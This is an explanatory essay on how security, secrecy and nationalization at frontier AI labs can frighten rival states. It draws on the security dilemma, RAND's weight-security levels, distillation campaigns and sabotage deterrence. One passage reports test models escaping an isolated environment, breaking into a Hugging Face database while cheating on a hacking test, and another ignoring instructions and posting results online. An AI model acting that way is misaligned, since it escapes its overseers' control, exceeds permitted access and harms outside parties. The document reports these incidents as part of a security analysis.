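# How secrecy and security at AI projects can frighten rival states

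## What is being locked down, and why protection can look like a threat

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. Foreign governments have good reason to steal them. To prevent this, officials, researchers and the companies have proposed tighter security inside the laboratories, state secrecy over results, and even government ownership. But a state that cannot see what a foreign AI project has achieved may overestimate it and respond by racing harder, by sabotage, or by refusing an agreement it cannot verify. Scholars of international relations have studied much the same problem with navies, fortresses and missiles.

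In a hypothetical case, an American AI laboratory stops publishing its research. Over six months it vets its staff again and moves its training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, to a fenced site with its own power supply. An analyst in a rival state's intelligence service has satellite pictures of the site, a list of publications that ends in March and a few job advertisements, and her minister wants to know what they mean. At least four explanations fit all of this evidence. The company may have found a spy, or one of its systems may have done something so valuable that the company wants to keep it secret. The government may have quietly taken charge, or the company may fear its own models and want to contain them more securely.

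Parts of the case have already happened. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers, a Saudi national, with planting it. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cited former employees who said that anyone with access to the company's code could once see the details of many of its projects. In August, according to one unnamed source, an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were recruiting from the American intelligence services. Hiring a former CIA officer is a sensible way to counter spies, but Beijing could see it as evidence that the company and the agency now work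 together.

### Lockdown, classification, nationalization

A laboratory locks itself down when it restricts access, vets staff and stops publishing. Hardening is the part of a lockdown that makes a project more difficult to steal from, spy on or damage. Governments can help without taking over. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that they share classified threat intelligence with laboratories, pay for protection that no single company could justify commercially, and adapt personnel vetting to people who handle sensitive AI capabilities.

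When information is classified, the state decides who may know it and punishes those who disclose it without permission. This does not require state ownership, since private defence contractors build secret aircraft. A laboratory can also receive classified warnings about hackers and remain free to publish its own results.

Nationalization puts development under government ownership or direction. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, saw this as a sign that the idea of a state-led race was gaining influence in Washington. But people want nationalization for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving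 a dangerous technology in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute opposes nationalization in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which treats ownership as the extreme case among many political controls over new technology. Many of those controls stop short of ownership. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive to a frontier developer, ostensibly over cyber security risks, and the developer remained a private company (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

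A project under state direction could in principle be easier for foreigners to inspect than a private one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It acknowledges that adversaries could feel threatened by advanced AI and proposes reassuring them with verifiable commitments. The project would also need very high information security, and whether outsiders could verify its commitments without weakening that security is a hard technical question. The proposal does at least treat who runs a project and what outsiders may learn about it as separate questions.

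### What a project can hide

Secrecy of technique covers how a system works and how its makers built it: the code, the algorithms and the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run a copy. Secrecy of progress covers how capable the systems are and how fast they improve. Secrecy of existence covers the fact that there is a project or a site. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, tried to hide all three, but an AI company does not have to.

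For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Experts noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. Anthropic was open about this progress but kept the models to itself. A foreign intelligence service that depends on those standards therefore received accurate but unwelcome news, and knew only what the company chose to announce.

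A single contract can protect an AI company's techniques while letting outsiders see its progress. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, but will withhold some kinds of information, including model architectures, the internal designs of its systems. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes both this agreement and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking such designs. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information; they dispute its account. METR also ran a pilot inside OpenAI, and said afterwards that the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Such redactions may protect designs, but outsiders can't tell whether they also hide results.

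A project's existence is the hardest of the three to hide. Katzke and Futerman point to the energy use, construction, supply chains and movements of researchers that a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) would involve. Satellites can observe a data center being built. They add that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, could make such a project easier to hide. They also conclude that China would probably realize if the United States came near to superintelligence. That conclusion seems weaker, because outsiders can judge how much computing a project can do from its buildings and power lines, but can learn much less about what it has produced, especially if better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given amount of computing buys. A lockdown therefore usually leaves outsiders able to see the site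 but having to guess at the project's progress.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why one state's protection worries another in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Within a country, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Between states, protection often threatens others even when no one intends harm. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off anyone's colonies. When Germany built a fleet before 1914, the British thought it obvious that their own fleet was defensive and Germany's was not, while the Germans saw that the British navy left their trade and colonies vulnerable.

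Securing model weights against theft looks much more like putting bars on a window than building a battleship. This is a serious objection to the worry that such security will frighten rivals, and Jervis's own examples support it. He counts hardening missile sites as purely defensive because a thicker silo does not make a first strike any easier. If locking down a laboratory only prevented theft, a rival with no plans to steal from it would have little to fear.

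Jervis also explains that strong defenses do not always reassure, because aggressors use them too. Criminals wear bulletproof vests just as policemen do, and Hitler built a line of forts just as France built the Maginot Line. By Churchill's account, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany's western fortifications stood, the countries of Central Europe would start to think differently about their foreign policies, since France could no longer march in to help them. Defenses protect whatever their owner does behind them. A missile in a hardened silo can be used for retaliation or for attack, and so, on most views, could a very capable AI system. Jervis treats concealment differently from fortification. He writes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he sees the same principle in the common ban on carrying concealed weapons. A lockdown usually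 involves both, since guarding the weights resembles building a fort and hiding progress is closer to carrying a concealed weapon.

For Jervis, how much this matters depends on two things. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Suppose defense is cheap enough that each side can cancel a rival's new spending by spending half as much. One state adds 100, the other answers with 50, the first with 25, and the race dies out at a total of about 200. If cancelling 100 takes 100 or more, the responses do not shrink and the race can continue indefinitely. An advantage to the offense also rewards whoever strikes first, so a state cannot safely wait for clear evidence of what the other is doing. Believing that offense has the advantage is enough to produce these effects, even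 if the belief is false. Europe's leaders in 1914 thought that attack would win quickly, and they acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved them wrong.

The other condition is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. When they can, peaceful states recognize each other, and everyone gets some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

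| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes close. | A security dilemma, but a milder one: states can often be safe together. Most of history. |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, yet aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently, and attackers give warning. | Doubly stable. Europe around 1905, had its leaders understood the weapons they owned. |

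### Why a guarded data center is hard to read

Civilian and military AI seem hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that they are deeply intertwined and often functionally identical, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about identifying superintelligence projects, because these would need the very largest data centers and would stand out from ordinary commercial AI. Such a project might be recognizable as frontier work, but the companies that sell AI to the public also train on enormous clusters, and a rival can't tell from a cluster's size what its owner intends.

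Everything outsiders can see of the hypothetical laboratory is equally consistent with caution and with a bid for dominance. In either case, the laboratory would vet its staff, because its model weights are worth stealing, and it would stop publishing. A company that doubts its ability to control its own models would adopt similar security measures, and in 2026 the leading laboratories were publicly expressing that doubt.

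Suppose an analyst in a rival state starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a project is a bid for dominance, and is sure that such a project would lock down. If four in five cautious companies would also lock down, seeing a lockdown should raise her suspicion only to about 12 per cent. If just one in ten would, it should rise past 50. A lockdown is therefore alarming mainly where it is unusual, which is an argument for making good security routine early, before anyone has much to hide. In both cases, the lockdown also deprives her of papers, product releases and loose talk that might have lowered her suspicion.

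### Fast worlds and slow ones

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The same lead gives a larger advantage when takeoff is faster. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the front-runner about a fifth more capable than its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the front-runner about ninety times as capable.

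A decisive advantage is a superiority large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI could provide one only if the jump in military capability were extremely rapid, since otherwise rivals would keep up or step in, and if it defeated nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear state can use decoys, vary its routines and keep its weapons off any network. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a rival's fear of such a breakthrough could set off an attack even if the breakthrough is a fantasy.

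AI is offense-dominant if attacking with it is easier or cheaper than defending against it. A stolen model would then do more harm than defenders with equally good models could prevent.

Together, these points suggest that locking down AI projects helps when progress is fast and offense has the advantage, but backfires when progress is slower. In the fast case, one theft can wipe out a lead that was about to matter enormously, or put a dangerous tool into careless hands, and rivals have little time to worry about what they cannot see. In the slow case, the lead erodes however tight the security is, and rivals have years to grow suspicious, arm and interfere. Sarah Kreps gives some support to the claim about the slow case, since she sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. However, she recommends speed together with openness, and Miles Brundage replies that speed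 is itself the hazard. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a feedback loop that could make the damage worse, in which competition pulls AI toward central control and tighter security, while mistrust blocks the credible checks that might have calmed the competition.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if espionage works, rivals keep pace with an American project, and if it fails, the project may provoke military intervention. Jervis gives a reason to take the risk of intervention seriously, since states are quickest to act on ambiguous evidence when offense has the advantage. Offense dominance makes both a stolen model and a frightened rival more dangerous, so the case for tight security depends mostly on a takeoff fast enough to leave the rival too little time to notice and strike.

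## What locking down protects

The case for tight security is strongest if AI progress is about to become very fast, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expected when he wrote "Lock Down the Labs" in June 2024. The chapter is part of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that brought the idea of a government AI project into Washington's security debate. OpenAI had recently dismissed him from a research job, allegedly for leaking. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), before his dismissal he had written an internal memo criticizing the company's security.

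### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner begins with the model's weights. They fit in one large file, and whoever copies it gets the product of all the money and talent that went into the model. He concedes that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have gained China little. He fears the theft of a later model that can do AI research by itself. A thief could immediately put copies of that model to work on developing its successor, even if the thief had been far behind until then.

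He thought protecting a laboratory's techniques was arguably more urgent than protecting its weights. These "algorithmic secrets" let a laboratory get more capability out of the same chips. He estimated the improvement at about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result needs roughly a third as much computing each year. At that rate, keeping the secrets for two years gives a laboratory the same advantage as a cluster ten times as large, and keeping them for four years gives it the advantage of one a hundred times as large. Laboratories used to publish most of this work, so there was little to steal, but the leading ones have stopped. He pointed out that Washington was imposing heavy costs on American investors to make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, while American researchers were giving away a similar advantage by talking carelessly about their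 work.

His next premise is that states can steal the secrets they want. Intelligence services have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, infiltrated an atomic weapons program that was not connected to the internet, and copied 22 million security clearance files from the American government. He says the AI laboratories gave thousands of people access to their most important secrets and did almost no background checks.

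The argument for protecting a lead concerns safety as well as rivalry. A country that is one or two years ahead can stop for six months if its models start to behave dangerously, but one that is only a month or two ahead can't stop at all without losing the race. Secure data centers take years to design and build, so a laboratory that waits until its models are worth stealing must then either let them be stolen or stop development while it catches up on security.

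Aschenbrenner also answered the complaint that security slows research down. He argued that a country that works at 90 per cent of full speed and keeps its results has a larger advantage than one that works at full speed and loses everything. But a company that tightens security alone falls behind its competitors, so he thought companies would not do enough without the government. He cited a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite. German physicists then made an error in their own graphite measurement, had nothing to check it against, and took a worse route towards a bomb.

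The claim that secrecy would preserve the lead in techniques is probably the weakest part of the argument, because Chinese laboratories invent techniques too. Harris and Harris, who agree with Aschenbrenner about nearly everything, credit three ideas in DeepSeek's V3 model with making training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek published all three. If a rival can find such techniques for itself, secrecy preserves the lead only until it does. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the best-documented copying since he wrote has been of what models produce rather than the methods used to build them.

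### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose an American laboratory is four months ahead of a Chinese one. At today's pace, that lead matters a good deal to customers but probably would not settle a contest between states. If the American laboratory then automates its research and works ten times faster, the Chinese laboratory, still working at the old speed, needs four months to reach the point at which the Americans automated. In that time the Americans make as much progress as they would in forty months at today's pace.

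If thieves steal the model on the day of the switch, need two weeks to get it running, and have as many chips as the Americans, they stay two weeks behind. Two weeks at the new speed is about five months of progress at the old one, so the theft cuts the American lead from forty months to about five.

But stealing the file doesn't give the Chinese laboratory more chips. If it has a fifth as many as the Americans, and the speed of automated research rises in proportion to chips (a crude assumption), it moves at twice today's pace instead of ten times. In the remaining three and a half months it makes seven months of progress, and the Americans are still thirty-three months ahead. To do better, the thieves would have to steal the newer models as well, so an attacker who can stay inside the American laboratory's network is much more dangerous than one who gets in once.

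Harris and Harris take a similar view of chips. Stealing a base model immediately erases the victim's lead in training, and may even reverse it, because the thief keeps its own discoveries and its unspent budget. But a victim with more chips to run the model on can still get better performance from it. Aschenbrenner was less reassured, because he thought China might well end up building larger clusters than the United States.

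### Terrorists and escaping models

A terrorist group needs far fewer chips than a state in a race, because it only has to use the model, not improve it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

A company can watch what people do with its closed models. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that their users had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without an account that the company could ban. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless", because users can remove them. A company also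 can't recall weights once they are public.

Guarding an American model keeps its abilities from terrorists only until an open model catches up. Moonshot, a Chinese company, gives away the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which by the company's account trails the best American systems but beats some of them at certain tasks. The delay could still give defenders time to prepare vaccines or repair software.

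Security also helps contain the AI systems themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, while cheating on a test of hacking ability. A day earlier, it had said that another unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could also use a capable internal model to send the model's weights to a foreign government.

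Many of the same barriers work against both a thief and an escaping model. Isolating the network and limiting how much data can leave a building make it harder for either to get the weights out. But personnel measures such as guards and staff vetting, which make up much of a lockdown, do little to contain a model already operating inside the laboratory.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

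| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of defense |
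| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in the priority of the operations they are meant to stop. An intelligence service may run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant for. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the top one. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major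 power.

Security becomes much more burdensome at higher levels. Engineers at SL4 already give up a good deal of convenience and speed. At SL5, they aren't allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a serious failure. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or impossible.

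Locking down would also make staffing harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that government background checks can take months or years, and that by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks such fears exaggerate what SL5 would require. Most work in a laboratory doesn't involve reading the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

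Selling the model may be harder to reconcile with SL5 than hiring is. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet. A company with millions of customers would have to invent one or withhold its best model from them.

RAND's levels cover only the weights. RAND left out code and model architectures partly because they are harder to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people need to know it. Aschenbrenner's algorithmic secrets therefore fall mostly outside the scheme. He thought that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough and that a laboratory could vet and monitor them closely. Even if he is right, protecting ideas means restricting what researchers publish and whom they talk to, which reduces scientific openness far more than guarding a file does.

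The measures in RAND's overview do not include hiding how capable a model is. A company could in principle meet all five security levels and still publish every test result. Hiding capabilities, the secrecy most likely to worry a rival state, therefore goes beyond securing the model's weights and needs its own justification.

### What Gladstone AI heard

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. Over twelve months they interviewed more than a hundred people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces soldiers and former state hackers. They concluded that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets. Insiders had told them in an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

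A former special forces operator who toured a data center worth about $2 billion said he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the center's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and remove the company's most valuable model weights. He said the company had left the flaws open for months, and he did not know whether it had since fixed them.

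Outsiders can check parts of this. Harris and Harris regard the controllers on server boards as a target for sabotage, and anyone can look up who makes them. One Taiwanese firm makes about 70 per cent. Their sources inside the laboratories also seem to have understood the pace of the work. In early 2025 they expected AI to write 75 per cent of their laboratory's code by the end of that year, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

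The central claim, that China has penetrated the laboratories, is much harder to test. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, and the published text has long redactions. Much of the support is a former defense official's assessment and the reasoning that secrets so easy to steal must already have been stolen. Harris and Harris say that we "should assume" China has all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its leading companies, but they admit they have no specific information about which companies those would be.

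Repetition has made the claim look better supported than it is. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) relies heavily on Gladstone for its account of how weak the laboratories' security is. It also calls the laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner had quoted a year earlier. In the same passage, Andreessen called it "my own assumption" that China was downloading the laboratories' research every night.

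A lack of public proof doesn't refute Harris and Harris either. RAND's experts warned that most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that governments never reveal the great majority of the most advanced attacks. The interviews are good evidence that a capable state could have stolen from these laboratories, but much weaker evidence that China already has everything worth stealing.

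### Thefts, leaks and copies

The clearest public case of theft is modest. According to an American indictment, an engineer at Google pasted the company's confidential AI material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at first. RAND knew of one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. It attributed neither incident to a foreign state.

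The developers say little publicly about their security. Google DeepMind was unusually frank in 2024, when, by Aschenbrenner's account, it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. A year later, Harris and Harris heard that most laboratories had improved somewhat, but not enough to resist a state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4, but stressed that no company had stated this publicly. Former OpenAI employees described years of lax access to the company's code, and a recording device was found in its conference room. Both suggest that even the lower levels are hard to maintain.

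The largest known transfer of American AI capability to China happened without a break-in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. The technique is standard and often legitimate. But in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it against American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

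Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes how the agencies think the siphoning works. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and spread millions of requests across them. Middlemen known as "transfer stations" hide which country the requests come from. By mid-2026 Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step. The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as its training cost, because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

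Distillation may be getting cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint claims its researchers used a flaw in an OpenAI feature to move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. Such records are valuable training material because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

These campaigns are hard to reconcile with the claim that China already has everything. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the companies that Harris and Harris thought had probably received stolen secrets, yet both apparently went to great trouble to copy American models from their outputs. A company that knew every American technique might still want those outputs as training data, but if it had the models' weights, it could generate the outputs on its own computers.

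A fence around a data center does little against distillation, since the copying goes through the same connection that serves paying customers. The agencies advise companies to check identities more carefully and to watch for accounts that run day and night. They also suggest that companies secretly send suspected copiers to a weaker model or vary the answers they receive. The analyst in a rival state could then no longer be sure she was testing the real model, and using the public product is one of the few direct ways to measure an American company's progress.

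### Terrorists first, or superpowers?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call security against a superpower "implausible". They would defend model weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not against the most capable states. One reason is cost. Another is that states can deter one another, in their view by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, whereas nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group.

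The higher security levels take much more time and money to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides SL3 into 262 specific controls and estimates that a company could introduce them step by step in six to twelve months. For SL4, a specialist who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris to expect at least a year and a half to two years and a "massive investment". He thought SL5, the top level, would almost certainly need data centers built from the ground up. The SL5 Task Force is already developing prototypes and a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a blog survey of the field.

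The two camps agree about what to do first. Aschenbrenner also wanted the laboratories to begin by defending against ordinary criminals and routine industrial espionage, and to add stronger measures as China's efforts grew. They disagree about whether to go on to SL5, which is easier to justify the faster one expects takeoff to be. In a slow takeoff, SL5 looks like a lot to spend on protecting a model that will be out of date within a year.

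Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back terrorist and criminal groups, so stopping these groups takes many measures from SL4 and SL5. Chinese companies also tend to give their models away. If one of them copies an American model's abilities and then publishes its own model's weights, terrorists get those abilities without attacking anyone. Keeping a capability from terrorists may therefore mean keeping it from Chinese companies too, at least while they continue to publish their weights.

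Security that stops only terrorists, however, still lets a great power see what an AI project is doing. Harris and Harris complain that China may have a better idea of OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does. If so, China has little need to assume the worst about what OpenAI has built, and SL5 would take that knowledge away. But their sources feared that China would watch until an American laboratory came close to superintelligence, take what it needed, and then sabotage the rest.

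## How a rival moves from not seeing to acting

Whether a state attacks a foreign AI project depends first on what its officials believe the project has achieved. Before the laboratory in the hypothetical case fenced itself in and stopped publishing, the analyst thought there was a 10 per cent chance it was hiding a breakthrough. She now has to decide how much these changes should affect her estimate.

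### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose nine in ten laboratories with a breakthrough stop publishing to hide it, and one in ten without a breakthrough also stops, perhaps because of a lawsuit or a spy. Among a hundred laboratories like this one, ten have a breakthrough, and nine of those stop publishing. Of the ninety without one, nine also stop. Half of the eighteen silent laboratories therefore have a breakthrough, so if this laboratory suddenly stops publishing, the analyst should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. If it keeps publishing, her estimate should drop to about 1 per cent, because only one of the eighty-two laboratories still publishing has a breakthrough.

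This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Silence raises her estimate so much because it is nine times as likely after a breakthrough as without one. If every laboratory kept everything secret all the time, silence would be equally likely with or without a breakthrough, and her estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

A lockdown is weaker evidence of a breakthrough than a sudden end to publication, because laboratories lock down for many reasons. If 80 per cent of laboratories with a hidden breakthrough would lock down, and 30 per cent of those without one, an analyst who put the chance of a breakthrough at 10 per cent should raise it to about 23 per cent. A lockdown usually ends publication too. A careless analyst who counts the two as independent clues would arrive at 73 per cent, although a single management decision may have produced both.

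A laboratory that normally publishes but goes quiet when it has something to hide will alarm its rivals whenever it goes quiet. One that never publishes avoids this alarm but can't reassure rivals by continuing to publish. If a politician's boast or a huge order of chips raises the analyst's suspicion to 25 per cent, continued publication could lower it to about 4 per cent, while under permanent secrecy it would stay at 25.

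These results depend on guesses about how laboratories behave. If three in ten laboratories without a breakthrough go quiet, instead of one in ten, silence raises her estimate only to 25 per cent. Laboratories with a breakthrough might also keep publishing routine papers to hide it. If half of them did, continued publication would lower her estimate only to about 6 per cent, and silence would raise it only to 36 per cent.

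### From suspicion to sabotage

Under a simple rule, sabotage is worthwhile for a rival state when the probability of a breakthrough, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the expected loss from the sabotage itself. For example, the state might lose 100 if the breakthrough is real and nobody stops it, and 20 if it carries out sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the probability of a breakthrough is above 20 divided by 100, or 20 per cent.

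| What the analyst sees | Her estimate | Expected loss if her state does nothing | With sabotage costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden silence | 50% | 50 | Sabotage |
| A lockdown | 23% | 23 | Sabotage, narrowly |
| Permanent secrecy | 10% | 10 | Hold back |
| Continued publication | About 1% | About 1 | Hold back |

A state that followed this rule after every lockdown would attack a laboratory with no breakthrough about three times in four. It would still be acting rationally, given its estimates of the stakes. Rivals may therefore attack a laboratory even when they think it probably has no breakthrough.

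Permanent secrecy does well in the table only because the analyst started at 10 per cent. If she had started at 25 per cent, a permanently secret laboratory would always be above the threshold, while one that published until it had something to hide would cross it in 30 cases out of 100. The safer policy therefore depends partly on how suspicious the rival already is, and a government that has spent years talking about winning an AI race probably faces a suspicious rival.

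The harm to the state from carrying out sabotage depends on the kind of sabotage. If quiet, untraceable interference would do it only 5 units of harm, a suspicion of 5 per cent is enough to justify interfering, and even the permanently secret laboratory is a target. If a missile strike would do it 60 units of harm, a suspicion of 50 per cent is too low to justify one. Ambiguous evidence is therefore much more likely to lead to covert sabotage than to open war, at least at first.

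The size of the loss is perhaps the hardest thing to estimate. If the minister puts the loss from a foreign breakthrough at 30 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 67 per cent and none of the four cases reaches it. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized RAND's research on whether the AI race makes war more likely. His answer was that it does, if people believe in powerful AI. He saw a trap in this for anyone who advises governments, because keeping officials uninformed seems crazy, but convincing them that AI will transform the world could make them readier to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of work on preventive action, says that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are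 unclear.

### The closing window

The rule above leaves out the choice to wait and find out more. Suppose another year of spying would settle whether the laboratory has a breakthrough, and the breakthrough would do no harm in the meantime. At a suspicion of 23 per cent, the rival can wait and sabotage the project only if the spying confirms a breakthrough. Its expected loss is then 23 per cent of 20, or a little under 5, compared with 20 if it acts now. Waiting is better even at a suspicion of 50 per cent, when the expected loss is 10.

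The answer changes if the project will be out of reach in a year, because its owner will have moved it underground or it will be too far ahead to stop. Waiting then means an expected loss of 23, while acting now still means a loss of 20. The rival now has a reason to attack, even though the evidence and the stakes are the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the mere pursuit of an AI superweapon could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

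A lockdown can be dangerous because it raises the rival's suspicion a little and suggests that spying and sabotage will soon become harder. The second effect may matter more, since a patient rival can tolerate much suspicion as long as it expects to be able to act later.

The leading country can also run out of time to act. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely to start with a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than with one trying to prevent a monopoly. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. If they are right, secrecy at the trailing project deserves as much attention as secrecy at the leading one. An American government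 that had AGI but couldn't see how close China was to it would face the same decision as the analyst.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the temptation to sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state doesn't make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

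*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all of AI research and design their own successors. Rivals would fear that a state attempting this might lose control of the AI, or might keep control and use it against them. The paper argues that either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so a promise of good intentions would not be enough to reassure it.

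"Superintelligence Strategy" sets out an escalation ladder, an ordered list of increasingly hostile responses: spying, covert sabotage (including the theft of model weights), open cyberattack, physical attacks on data centers, and wider hostilities. Its three authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because quieter means would work. They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

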